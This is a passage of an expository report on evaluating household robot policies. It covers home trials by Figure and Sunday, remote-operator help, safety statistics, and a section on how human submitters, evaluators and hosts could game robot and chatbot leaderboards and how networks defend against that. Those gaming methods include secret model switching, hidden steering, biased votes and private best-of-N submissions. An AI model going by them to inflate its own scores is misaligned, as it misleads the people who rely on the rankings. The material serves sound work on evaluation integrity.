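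A hired evaluator stays with the robot, so residents and passers-by are only part of the surroundings and don't have to operate, reset or repair anything. This removes the most serious difficulty of a home test.

Nguyen and colleagues blur faces and anonymise identities in their recordings. But a policy also needs camera images during the trial, and these may leave the building unblurred. If the policy runs on a remote server, the images go to that server, and a frontier agent's images go to its maker's online service. A household may agree to the publication of blurred videos without agreeing to these transfers, so a consent form should cover both.

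Bystanders can't easily check what happens to such images. According to O'Shei (2026), in *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs*, the project plans to publish every trial, including the failures, so outsiders will be able to check the scores. O'Shei argues that records of arms slipping or dropping things are more useful to developers than another leaderboard score, because curated training data rarely include examples of a robot recovering from mistakes.

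Testing in a food court exposes the policy to real lighting, noise and clutter, but most of the tasks are still short jobs at a table. The time limit is 25 seconds for opening a drawer and 90 seconds for putting a cup away. The humanoid's tasks in Malaysian homes are more like housework, and no policy completed any of them.

### Figure's 30 rented homes

The humanoid maker Figure ran the most controlled of the recent company tests. Its chief executive, Adcock (2026), announced on 17 September that the company had rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, and posted four hours of video. The robot ran a policy called Helix 2.5 and had to tidy a living room, make a bed and fold towels.

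According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a trial succeeded only if the robot finished the whole job. It had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, or fold a towel completely and place it in a basket. When it made a bed, the pillows and the corners of the cover had to reach the top third of the bed and lie flat. A trial failed if a person intervened for safety. The robot used the same policy in every home, without adjustment.

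Figure calls the test "zero-shot", meaning the policy had not trained for the test conditions. It had trained on all three jobs, but in other places and with other objects. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the training data for these jobs.

爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5 succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%. A comparison policy with the same design and the same training for the three jobs, but without initial training on Index, Figure's large collection of recorded human behaviour, succeeded in 9%. Both policies were tested under the same reset conditions, and 爱范儿 describes the evaluation as blind.

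The 47-point gap is strong evidence that training on Index helped. If the 420 trials were spread evenly over the homes, with a correlation of 0.05 between trials in the same home, the margin of error would be only about six points either way. Blinding may have been imperfect, because evaluators could probably recognise a policy that failed nine times out of ten, but strict criteria such as "every toy in the basket" leave little room for favouritism.

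Figure compared two of its own policies, so the results don't show how Helix 2.5 would do against another company's policy. Figure also chose the homes and the jobs. It had rented the homes, so it could prepare each one for testing, whereas in ordinary use a family lives in the home while the robot works.

To achieve a 56% success rate at tidying 14 toys, a robot must succeed with each toy about 96% of the time, assuming the same independent chance of success for each one. But a robot that leaves nearly half its jobs unfinished still needs supervision at home. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes the remaining distance to dependable housework as substantial.

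爱范儿 also compares Helix 2.5 with Figure's previous policy, Helix 02, which had to train on data from the place where it would work. In 30 unfamiliar homes, Helix 2.5 matched the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single site, with half as much adaptation data. The result is encouraging but less reliable than the comparison with the 9% policy, because Helix 02 and Helix 2.5 worked in different places.

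### Sunday's volunteer families

Sunday, another company in the Bay Area, put its robot into occupied homes. When it opened applications in November 2025, it planned to choose 50 households, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了* (周, 2026) reports that Sunday's wheeled robot, Memo, had worked in 20 homes by 4 December 2026, which the company had selected from its waiting list.

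Memo only folded and sorted laundry, and it received no further training in the new homes. Over several weeks it did 121 folding jobs, about six per home, and handled 1,860 garments with no hardware failures. Sunday calls this the largest deployment of robot manipulation in homes so far. Figure's test covered more homes, but Sunday's robots worked for families who wanted their laundry folded.

With no trained evaluator in the room, the robot's design has to limit the harm from a mistake. Sunday writes on its website that software caps Memo's speed and that the robot does most tasks at half a person's natural pace. Its arms give way when pushed. Memo also stays upright if the power fails, whereas a humanoid that balances on two legs may fall over.

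Sunday had tested the same family of policies in July 2026 and announced a success rate above 99% for folding clothes in unfamiliar homes. According to humanoid.guide, the conditions included inside-out trousers, very dark and very bright rooms, and shirts from baby sizes to 8XL. People knocked clothes to the ground while Sunday's robot, Memo, was folding them, and a child played with Lego beside it. These variations make the test more demanding than folding a few identical towels. However, Sunday evaluated its own robot, and a child playing nearby without incident is little evidence about the risk of rare accidents.

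Sunday's chief executive, Tony Zhao, has criticised robot demonstrations for hiding the test conditions and how many attempts the robot needed. IT之家's *美国初创公司发布机器人AI模型ACT-2，宣称在陌生家庭叠衣成功率超99%* (2026) reports that Sunday has proposed a reporting standard called Solve, under which companies would state which tasks a robot can do, where they tested it, and how much further training or human assistance it needs in a new place. This would be a clear improvement on an edited video. Companies should also publish the number of trials and let someone else check the results.

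### Counting help from remote operators

According to 周, Memo worked without remote control for 99.8% of its task time. People were involved in the other 0.2%, for an average of less than three minutes at a time. The share of jobs that Memo finished without help is probably lower than 99.8%.

Suppose a folding job takes an hour. The 121 jobs then take 7,260 minutes, and 0.2% of that is about 14.5 minutes of human help. That is about five interventions if each lasted three minutes, or about 15 if each lasted one minute. If each intervention happened in a different job, between 4% and 12% of jobs would need help. Both are respectable results for a new home robot, but a family that has to wait for a remote operator in one job out of eight will not think of the robot as 99.8% autonomous.

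The humanoid NEO, made by 1X, relies on people much more. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes in late 2026, at $20,000 or $499 a month, and that operators would control it at first. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) describes a company expert remotely supervising the robot during chores it can't yet do alone. It also cites *MIT Technology Review*'s assessment that NEO still needs a remote operator for most tasks.

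A success rate for NEO would measure the policy and the remote operator together, although a buyer may be happy with remote help, since the dishes get done either way. Remote help also means that a stranger may see inside the home, and Mielnik mentions doubts about privacy for this reason. Sunday states that Memo does not need to learn through remote control in people's homes, because its training data come from people wearing sensor gloves. That addresses data collection, but a person who steps in to help still needs to see what the robot is doing.

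Robot makers often don't disclose in their videos whether a person is controlling the robot. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) looked at ten videos from robot makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as autonomous, one was partly labelled, and five had no label. Token Runner could not check the tenth, from 1X. Viewers can't treat an unlabelled video as evidence about a policy, even though the robot may have been acting autonomously.

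### Volunteer homes and blind comparisons

The three largest recent efforts make different choices about selection, reporting and human help.

| | Sunday's volunteer homes | Figure's rented homes | RoboColosseum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of places | Company selects from a waiting list | Company rents them | Project uses its own network of sites |
| Choice of tasks | Company: laundry | Company: three chores | Evaluators in the Open Track; project in the Fine-tune Track |
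| Published results | Totals for jobs, garments and remote help | Success counts and four hours of video | Success and progress; all trials planned for release |
| Human help | Share of task time | A safety intervention counts as a failure | A safety stop counts as a failure in the Fine-tune Track |
| Policies compared | One | Two of Figure's own | Eight systems from different developers |

The choice of homes can distort a result, just as an evaluator's favourite object positions can. A company has practical reasons to start with homes that are near its office, have no stairs, and belong to patient owners who are keen on robots. These homes are also likely to be easier for the robot. A high success rate in them is an achievement, but it should not be assumed to hold in homes that the company would have turned down.

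*HomeLoop* screened out about a third of its combinations because a required object was missing or the robot could not reach or carry what it needed. Its success rates therefore cover only the rest. A company could likewise publish how many applicants it rejected and why, or it could draw homes at random from all applicants who meet stated requirements.

Volunteers may also report problems unevenly. A family that waited a year for a free robot may forgive a badly folded shirt out of gratitude, while another may stop using the robot without explaining why. Blind comparisons avoid the bias from gratitude, because the evaluator has no reason to favor either policy. They also make it harder to leave out failures, since the software can record every trial from the start.

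A blind comparison is better for choosing between two policies. Sunday's figures come from a single policy, so they don't show whether another policy would have folded the same laundry faster or with less help.

### Why home trials are still needed

A mug trial lasts 20 seconds, so it doesn't test whether a robot can find its charger. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) argues that long deployments expose reliability gaps and maintenance work that short trials rarely reveal. It advises teams to plan from the start to log missed dockings, lost network connections, clock errors and the time the robot takes to recover. The families with the reminder robot had problems of this kind.

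Only long use can show whether a robot is worth having. A household may enjoy watching it fold towels in the first week but find it in the way by the tenth. Trials in care homes need to last long enough to show whether the robot saves staff work or adds to it through constant alerts. People also disagree about what counts as a good result, and a network's task card doesn't record their preferences. For example, one family may want its shirts folded in thirds, while another may just want them off the floor.

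Home trials can use blind comparisons without losing these advantages. A company with robots in 20 homes could randomly assign each load of laundry to an older or a newer policy, without telling the family which one was running. Both policies would then work for the same people, in the same rooms, over the same months, so an unusually difficult home would affect both. The company would publish the result of every job and note any human help. This would require no new hardware, but the company would have to be willing to publish the results even if the older policy performed better.

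## How scores can be gamed and what prevents it

First place on a robot leaderboard is good advertising, and the press has already presented the companies Dexmal and Simate as leaders of RoboDojo's ranking. Submitters, evaluators and hosts may all have reasons to distort results. In June 2026 Pertsch, who helped lead RoboArena, reported that its maintainers had found some evidence of manipulation and had changed their procedures. The papers that introduced RoboChallenge, ManipulationNet, RoboDojo and RoboColosseum report no cheating, but this is only weak evidence that none occurred, because hosts cannot detect some kinds of cheating.

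### Submitters and the model behind a score

Submitters to RoboChallenge run their own policies, so Yakefu and colleagues cannot check whether a submitter uses the named model or has a person steer the robot. A submitter could also load a separately tuned model for each task when the ranking calls for one general model. Yakefu and colleagues "try to believe in the integrity of the users" and encourage them to publish their models and code.

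RoboChallenge's first results suggest how much a submitter could gain by secretly replacing a general model with one tuned separately for each task. π0.5 succeeded more than twice as often with separate tuning as a single general version did. π0 succeeded 28.33% of the time with separate tuning and 9.00% as a general version. College volunteers trained the general versions, and how they trained them may explain some of the gap, but a dishonest submitter could plausibly double a score. RoboChallenge gives advance notice of each task, which would make the switch easy.

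Having a person steer the robot could raise scores even more, since expert operators completed every task when they controlled RoboDojo's robots by hand. Someone working from delayed camera images would probably do worse than those experts but still beat the policies.

If the host runs the submitted code, as in TOTO, the submitter cannot send commands or change the model during a trial. But one package could still contain thirty specialised models and select among them based on the instruction, so someone has to inspect the files.

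RoboDojo has stricter rules for a verified place on its leaderboard. Chen and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The official system tests the policy on all three real robot types. It also runs the simulated tasks three times with different random settings and publishes the average, so the submitter cannot report only the best run.
2. The system then tests the policy on hidden layouts. If the success rate differs significantly from the rate on the public layouts, the entry is invalid.
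3. The submitter releases the exact weights tested, along with the code, settings and instructions for running them.
4. RoboDojo publishes the videos and scores, and submitters can appeal against scoring errors.

Releasing the weights makes cheating riskier, because anyone with a copy of RoboDojo's test stand can run the released model and compare the results. A submitter could still run something else during the official test.

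The hidden layouts can expose strong overfitting but may miss milder cases. Suppose a policy succeeds in about 30% of 180 trials on the public layouts, and RoboDojo runs another 180 on hidden ones. The difference between the two success rates would have to be about 9.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. For a single task with ten trials of each kind, even a drop from nine successes to five would not be significant. The hidden layouts may also be harder by chance, which could disqualify a policy that has not overfitted, so the fairest check is whether its score drops more than other policies' scores do.

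RoboArena and RoboColosseum's Open Track avoid fixed test scenes by having evaluators invent new tasks. Atreya and colleagues also argue that policies still perform too poorly for developers to gain much by tuning them to a test. This argument has weakened since 2025, because fine-tuned policies now complete some short tasks every time.

### Recorded attempts on a team's own robot

Cheating is harder to prevent in ManipulationNet because the team being tested also controls the robot, the room and the camera. Chen and colleagues register each attempt, require a one-time code on camera, and use a protection based on *hashes*, which are short strings that software computes from files. Changing even one byte of a file changes its hash.

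1. At random moments during the attempt, the central server requests a video frame. The team's client computes the hash of that frame and sends it immediately.
2. The robot's software reports each completed step as it happens.
3. At the end, the client sends a hash of the whole video before it uploads the file.
4. The committee checks that the code is visible, the uploaded files match their hashes and the events in the video happen at the reported times. Only then do its judges score the attempt.

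A team with a slow connection can therefore upload its video hours later without being able to edit it unnoticed.

However, a matching hash cannot prove that the robot acted alone. Under ManipulationNet's user guide, teams declare their own level of autonomy, and a person in the next room could steer the arm without appearing on camera. The video also can't show whether someone has sanded a few hundredths of a millimetre off a steel peg, enough to matter for the tightest holes.

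ManipulationNet publishes verified results only with the team's consent, so a team could withhold a poor result and try again, although the weekly limit on attempts would slow this down. Publishing the number of registered attempts beside each score would let readers see how selective the team had been.

### Evaluators who recognise a policy

RoboChallenge's reference images make it hard for an evaluator to favour a policy by placing objects to its advantage. RoboColosseum's Open Track and RoboArena rely instead on random assignment and hidden names, which may not be enough to prevent this.

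In RoboArena's original design, evaluators receive the internet addresses of the two policy servers. Because of the credit exchange, many evaluators may also have submitted policies and would know their own server's address. Even if the network hid the addresses, these submitters could check their server's log to see whether it was busy during the first trial or the second. A simple remedy would be never to assign evaluators a policy from their own laboratory.

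RoboArena's evaluators receive the pair of policies before they choose a task, so an evaluator who recognises a policy can choose a task that suits it. RoboColosseum reduces this risk by having the evaluator define the task before the system assigns the policies.

Evaluators may also recognise a policy by how it moves. RoboColosseum's frontier agents stop after every movement and wait up to two minutes for an answer from their maker's service, while VLAs compute their movements much faster. An evaluator can probably tell an agent from a VLA within the first few movements, so the 901 comparisons between agents and VLAs may not have been blind. The main ranking uses success instead of the evaluator's preference, which leaves less room for favouritism. But the evaluator still judges success and can end a trial for safety, which counts as a failure.

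Nguyen and colleagues publish the agents' standard instructions, which also tell the agents to trust any feedback an operator sends during a trial. They do not report that any operator sent feedback, but the network should still record such messages because even one hint could give an agent an unfair advantage.

### The effect of dishonest votes

Suppose policies A and B are equally good and meet 200 times. One evaluator runs 20 of these comparisons and always votes for A, while the other 180 votes split evenly. A then has 110 wins, or 55%. On the scale where 400 points correspond to odds of 10 to 1, its lead over B is

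$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{110}{90} \approx 35 \text{ points}$$

A would win at least 110 of 200 honest comparisons about 9% of the time by chance, so the total alone would not look suspicious. The evaluator's own record would look suspicious, because an honest evaluator would choose A in all 20 comparisons only about once in a million. Networks should therefore compare each evaluator's votes with others' votes on the same pair. This check would probably miss ten people who each cast two dishonest votes, unless the network also looked for patterns within a laboratory or other group.

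Cheating is less effective when the dishonest evaluator sometimes mistakes one policy for the other. If the evaluator identifies A correctly only three times out of four, A gets 15 of the 20 votes and B gets five, so A's lead falls to about 17 points.

Random pairing makes cheating take more work. With seven policies in the pool, policy A appears in two out of seven comparisons on average, so the evaluator would have to run about 70 comparisons, or 140 trials, to get 20 chances to vote for it. That would take one person about 13 days at the average pace of RoboColosseum's operators. However, a RoboArena evaluator would earn 70 credits in the process.

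Careless votes are less harmful because they do not favour a particular policy. If a tenth of votes are random, a policy that should win 70% of its comparisons wins 68%, and its lead shrinks from 147 points to 131. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge they have not tested how well RoboArena withstands evaluators who deliberately enter random votes or misleading comments.

### What each defence requires

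Some defences work only if the host can control the policy or the robot.

| Defence | What it prevents | Suitable arrangements | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host runs the policy | Model switching and human steering | Code submission | One package can contain many specialised models |
| Random, blind assignment | Favouritism by evaluators | Code submission, policy server or remote robot | Evaluators may recognise a policy |
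| Registered attempts with hashed video | Edited videos and hidden retries | Any; designed for a team's own robot | Hidden steering and altered objects |
| Published videos and appeals | Scoring errors and bias | Any with video recordings | Videos don't show what computed the movements |
| Release of weights | Unverifiable claims about a model | Any; checking requires the same robot type | Someone has to repeat the test |
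| Hidden layouts or new tasks | Overfitting to known scenes | Any in which the submitter does not choose the task | Small samples miss mild overfitting |

A company that wants to keep its weights secret cannot release them or send them to the host, so others must take its score partly on trust. Outsiders can still check the scoring from published videos, as Ji and colleagues did when they rescored RoboChallenge's trials by machine.

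### Hosts with their own policies

The people who run the networks often build policies too.

| Network | Connection between the host and competing policies | Source |
|---|---|---|
| RoboArena | Pertsch, Finn and Levine also helped to develop π0-FAST, the strongest policy in the first study | Atreya and colleagues |
| RoboChallenge | The hosts' own fine-tuned versions of π0.5 and π0 took the first two places in the initial ranking | Yakefu and colleagues |
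| RoboColosseum | Five authors, including the corresponding author, Duan, also worked on MolmoAct2 | Nguyen and colleagues |
| RoboDojo | Companies may not fund or run official tests, but project co-leader Tianxing Chen is also an author of the policy EventVLA | Chen and colleagues |

RoboChallenge's connection goes beyond its baselines, since at least four names on its paper are also in the author list of DM0, which later entered the RoboChallenge ranking.

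Such connections are not evidence of cheating, since the people best able to test general policies are often those who build them. In RoboColosseum's Fine-tune Track, the hosts chose the tasks and trained every policy, yet MolmoAct2 did not come first on any robot type, which is some evidence against favouritism.

Hosts can influence a ranking without meaning to. When Nguyen and colleagues first fine-tuned GR00T N1.7, they trained only the part that produces actions, and the model learned to output the same prediction every time. After noticing this, they trained the whole model, except on the SO-101. If a host works this hard on some policies but not others, the ranking partly measures the host's effort. Letting each developer train or approve the tested version would help.

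The choice of tasks can matter just as much. On RoboColosseum's five Franka tasks, MolmoAct2 has an average success rate of 54.4% and LingBot-VLA v2 has 40.8%. Leaving out the marker task would put LingBot ahead by 51% to 46%, while leaving out the drawer task would widen MolmoAct2's lead to 68% to 26%. Hosts should therefore publish their tasks before they test any policy, and preferably let outsiders help choose them.

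### Selective submission in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, the language-model website that helped to inspire RoboArena, has been audited much more closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed 2 million comparisons covering 243 public models and found that Chatbot Arena let a few companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the same leaderboard.

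Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose each measured score has a standard error of $\sigma$ around the same true score $\mu$. The expected best of $N$ scores is

$$\mu + c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56, \quad c_{10} \approx 1.54, \quad c_{27} \approx 2.0$$

With a standard error of 10 rating points, the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 20 points from luck alone.

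Singh and colleagues tried this on the real website. They entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so chance may explain much of the difference, but a company that publishes only the higher score still gets the higher rank.

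Robot developers can do the same wherever a network allows private tests, but each version requires many physical trials. RoboDojo permits unlimited private development. One full round of its real tasks takes 202 minutes, so testing ten versions would take about 34 hours of robot time, and someone would have to reset the scene 1,800 times.

Submitting several versions of a policy and keeping the best score may raise the result only slightly. In RoboDojo's three repeats of its real tasks, π0.5's overall success rate had a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point. At that level of variation, the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 1.5 points by chance, much less than π0.5's 5.6-point lead over the next policy. Three repeats give only a rough estimate of the variation, and real versions may differ in quality.

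Selecting the best of several versions inflates the score much more when there is only one task. If ten versions each have a true success rate of 50% and get ten trials each, the best will score about 74% on average. That takes only 100 trials, so an impressive result on one task deserves more scepticism than a high average over many.

Companies with models on Chatbot Arena also had unequal access to its test data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights received 29.7% combined. When they increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a closely similar test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. New tasks therefore do not prevent overfitting if they resemble the old ones.

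In a robot network, a submitter's policy server receives the images and instructions from its trials, and these could reveal which tasks and rooms evaluators favour. This information is probably less valuable than chatbot prompts, because many of the recorded attempts fail and so do not show a robot how to succeed. RoboArena also releases trials publicly, so other developers can get similar data.

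Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Robot networks have another reason to keep all scores. A submitter can withdraw a policy by switching off its server, which would erase a bad score if the network then removed the policy's results.

A dishonest server could also examine the first image of each trial and stop answering whenever the task looked hard. RoboArena's central server cancels evaluations that run out of time, so a policy served this way might avoid many failures. To prevent this, a network could count an unanswered request as a failed trial unless its records show that the site's connection was at fault.

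## How much safety evidence a number of trials gives

Even an accurate leaderboard score measures how often a robot completes its task, not how often it does harm. A robot can fail a trial harmlessly by dropping an empty plastic cup, or pass one despite hitting someone's hand on the way to putting a mug on a coaster, if the success criteria cover only the mug. Serious harm should also be far rarer than failure, so a few hundred trials can rank policies well and still give almost no evidence about injuries.

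Kress-Gazit and colleagues recorded successes and collisions separately for three policies that used two arms to flip and serve a pancake.

| Policy | Successes | Trials with an unexpected collision |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 of 18 | 0 |
| B | 11 of 17 | 2 |
| C | 4 of 23 | 0 |

Policy B succeeded far more often than policy C, but it was the only one of the three policies that hit anything. Its two collisions are too few to show that B is more dangerous, because if all three policies were equally prone to collisions, both would involve B about 8% of the time. A reader who saw only the success rates would not know about the collisions.

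*SafeStage* (2026) calls a trial an *unsafe success* if the robot completes the instruction dangerously. The paper checks for danger before, during and after the movement, so a mug left half over the edge of a table could count against a policy even if it hasn't fallen.

### The bound from trials without harm

Suppose a policy has the same probability $p$ of doing harm in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that $n$ trials all pass without harm is $(1-p)^n$. At 95% confidence, the highest rate still compatible with a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

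$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works for large $n$ because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 25 trials the exact formula gives 11.3%. The Wilson interval gives 13% for the same record because it allows for errors in both directions.

| Trials without harm | Harm rate still possible | What the number corresponds to |
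|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3%, or 1 in 9 | One fine-tuned policy on one RoboColosseum task |
| 1,425 | About 1 in 480 | Average per system in RoboColosseum's Open Track |
| 11,398 | About 1 in 3,800 | Both trials in all 5,699 Open Track comparisons |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 2.4 years of testing at RoboColosseum's pace |

The Open Track rows assume a perfect record, so they show the strongest safety evidence those trials could have given. Nguyen and colleagues do not report how many of the trials caused harm or ended in a safety stop.

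Whether a harm rate of 1 in 3,800 is low depends on how much people use the robot. A household robot that does 20 small jobs a day does 7,300 a year, so it would do harm about twice a year. At 1 in 100,000, a household would have a harmful event about once every 14 years on average, but a company with robots in 1,000 homes would still have about 73 a year. That might be acceptable if the harm is a chipped plate, but not if it is a burn. A network therefore needs a separate count for each kind of harm.

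A policy can also have a clean record by luck. One that causes harm once in 10,000 trials on average has a 32% chance of completing 11,398 trials without a harmful event. If one harmful event does occur, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 474,000 trials instead of 300,000.

### Why the real bound is weaker

The figure of 1 in 3,800 pools eight systems on three robot types, but a buyer wants to know about one system on one robot. If the trials were spread evenly, that combination would have about 475 trials. Even if none of them caused harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 1 in 160.

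Trials at the same site are also correlated, which can matter even more for harm than for success. Suppose a policy is dangerous only near glass doors, because the robot's cameras don't detect them. Testing it a hundred times in a room without glass doors gives no information about that danger. In the extreme case, where harm depends only on the site, the trials at RoboColosseum's 124 sites count as only 124 trials, and up to 2.4% of all sites could be dangerous.

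The choice of tasks can hide a danger in the same way. Open Track evaluators choose tasks that seem feasible with the objects around them, and a sensible evaluator won't ask an untested policy to handle boiling water. If hot drinks make up 1 in 500 test tasks but 1 in 20 household tasks, any harm that comes only from hot drinks will be 25 times as frequent in homes as in the tests. A rate of 1 in 3,800 in the tests would then mean a rate of about 1 in 150 in homes.

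The evaluator's presence also affects the safety record. If an evaluator stops the arm just before it hits a vase, the record stays clean partly because of the evaluator. If evaluators catch nine dangerous movements out of ten, the policy alone would do harm ten times as often as recorded. The arm can also injure only people within its reach, so even a very erratic policy will have a clean injury record when the evaluator stands two metres from a table-mounted arm.

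Gao and colleagues treat safety and autonomy as separate qualities because fewer human interventions make a robot cheaper to run, but withholding help it needs can make it less safe. A network that advertises a low number of interventions could therefore encourage its evaluators to wait too long before stepping in.

Finally, a trial count applies only to the version of the policy that was tested. Retraining can fix a common failure and introduce a rare one, so 100,000 clean trials of the old version don't necessarily apply to the new one. RoboColosseum used a separate fine-tuned model for each policy and task, and tested each model in at most 25 trials.

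*X4Val* (2026) describes how to train a neural network on material such as simulations and records from earlier versions of a policy, then use its predictions to reduce uncertainty about real performance. This should help estimate an average success rate. It is less promising for rare harm, because old records without a harmful event don't show when harm occurs.

### Safety stops as data

Safety stops are the networks' most direct record of danger. RoboColosseum's published rule scores a trial as a failure if it is stopped because it risks damage to the robot or to objects in the scene, but the rule does not mention people.

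Evaluators stopped testing LingBot-VLA v2 on a drawer after one trial and GR00T N1.7 on a microwave after nine. Stopping was sensible, but the results give little evidence of how often the policies are dangerous. A policy that is dangerous in 5% of its trials has a 5% chance of being dangerous in the first one, so one dangerous trial can't rule out a rate that low. The published results don't include a count of the dangerous trials among GR00T's nine.

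A stop also depends on the evaluator's prediction, because the trial ends before the harm happens, so a nervous evaluator will stop more trials than a relaxed one. Blind pairs would correct for much of this, since the same evaluator watches both policies on the same task. RoboColosseum has already run trials in blind pairs, so publishing the number of stops for each system would let readers compare how dangerous the systems are without new trials. If the record also included the reason for each stop and the last few seconds of video, other people could judge what would probably have happened next.

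Software can count safety events in a way that doesn't depend on how nervous the person watching the robot is. RoboColosseum's server checks each movement from a frontier agent against the joint limits and a limit on the change per step, and the software at the robot trims commands that would take a joint too far. A policy whose commands need trimming in every trial is worth watching closely, even if it never hits anything. AutoEval's record of motor failures is also useful because it includes hard collisions that the success rate leaves out.

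### Measuring force, collisions and refusals

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for unsafe successes on a real SO-101 arm. The researchers fine-tuned SmolVLA, a small VLA, to put one of four packages into a box on a table with other household objects. It succeeded in 26 of 40 trials. In four of those successes, the package slipped in the gripper or fell too early but still ended up in the box. The robot also moved or tipped a different object in five trials, four of which failed.

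Four out of 26 is 15%, with a Wilson interval from 6% to 34%, and one researcher labelled each video once. None of these events injured anyone. A slipping packet of jelly does no harm, but a slipping glass of hot tea could. The pilot shows that unsafe successes occur on real hardware and that people can count them from ordinary video.

Video can't show how hard an arm presses, and the SO-101 has no force sensors. Fan and colleagues list what a real robot would need for each kind of measurement.

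| Event | What a real robot needs |
|---|---|
| The gripper loses contact with an object | Feedback from a standard gripper |
| A joint is under too much strain | Torque sensors in the joints, or readings of motor current |
| The arm hits itself | Joint angles and a geometric model of the arm |
| The arm presses on furniture | Calibrated torque sensors and a model of the scene |
| A held object presses on furniture | A calibrated force sensor at the wrist |
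| The robot moves another object | Extra cameras or markers that track the objects |

Most of this equipment exists, so a network could start by logging whatever its robots already measure. But no sensor on the robots can measure an impact between two other objects, such as when an arm knocks a mug into a vase.

The simulated part of the work covers many more policies. Fifteen of them succeeded in more than 90% of trials on a set of tabletop tasks, yet each broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of trials. The rules are strict, since moving a neighbouring object by more than 5 mm is a violation. To distinguish minor violations from serious ones, Fan and colleagues also grade severity on a scale from 0 at the limit to 1 at twice the limit. With a limit of 200 newtons for contact force, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and one of 300 newtons scores 0.5.

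The policies also ranked differently on safety than on success rate. GR00T N1.7's success rate was almost 25 points higher than the older OpenVLA's, but it followed the safety rules in 72.0% of trials, compared with 77.4% for OpenVLA.

A household robot should also refuse some instructions. *ROBOSHACKLES* (2026) tested this with scenes that put a person or a hand in danger, or that involved fire, electricity, water or a risk of falling. A safe policy should compute no movement in these scenes. Ten model families computed a movement in every hazardous case, and OpenVLA computed one in about 96% of them. The criterion is strict, because it counts any movement above a small threshold as unsafe, even one that would take the arm away from the hand. The results give no sign that the ten families can refuse, but they can't show how often a real arm would cause an injury, because the test examines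 only computed movements.

Near misses would provide more data than collisions because they happen more often, but a test network has to define them first. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), which uses simulation, defines them as moments when a robot and a person are less than 1.5 metres apart but do not collide shortly afterwards. An evaluator beside a table-mounted arm is within 1.5 metres much of the time, so the network would need a shorter distance, preferably one that increases with the arm's speed.

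### Stopping a comparison early

Evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance. In *sequential testing*, they check the evidence after every trial and stop when it is strong enough. Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every trial would raise the risk of a false result, so sequential methods use a different calculation.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose one called N-SCORE. It starts with an evidence score $X = 1$ and updates it after each pair of trials:

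$$X_{\text{next}} = X\,\bigl[1 + \xi\,(r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}})\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is each policy's progress score from 0 to 1, and $\xi$ controls how strongly one pair affects the evidence. The evaluator declares the new policy better when $X$ reaches 20. If the new policy is not better, $X$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the evaluator checks it. With $\xi$ fixed at 0.5, eight pairs in a row in which only the new policy succeeds would raise $X$ to about 26 and end the test. N-SCORE instead adjusts $\xi$ as results come in.

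Snyder and colleagues applied N-SCORE to recorded trials of five real tasks from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. The original evaluation used 50 trials per policy and task, or 500 in total. N-SCORE would have needed 286, and STEP, a method from *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) that uses only success and failure, would have needed 376. Much of the reduction comes from the progress scores. An older sequential method that also used progress scores needed only 260 trials on the same tasks, but on four RoboArena policies it needed 1,881, compared with 1,419 for N-SCORE. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a gap between policies that takes 80 trials to establish from successes and failures and 18 from graded scores.

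These methods assume independent trials under unchanging conditions, and they are designed to find the better of two policies. In tests for rare harm, stopping early saves trials only when a policy is dangerous. Suppose testers require a harm rate below 1 in 100,000. If a policy does harm once in 1,000 trials, they will see the first event after about 1,000 trials on average and can reject the policy then. If the policy is safe, they still have to complete all 300,000 trials.

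Graded measurements could help in assessing harm, as they do in assessing progress. Twenty-five trials without an injury are weak evidence of safety. The evidence would be stronger if the peak force in all 25 stayed below a tenth of the dangerous level, provided that rare situations don't produce far larger forces.

### Searching for dangerous conditions

Testers can also choose the conditions in which they expect to learn most. Liao and colleagues developed a method for this and tried it on their trials of a fine-tuned π0 doing three table tasks with varied object positions, table heights and camera viewpoints. The method starts with 30 random trials and fits a statistical model that predicts the policy's score in every untested condition and how uncertain each prediction is. It then picks the condition whose result should be most informative, adds that result and repeats.

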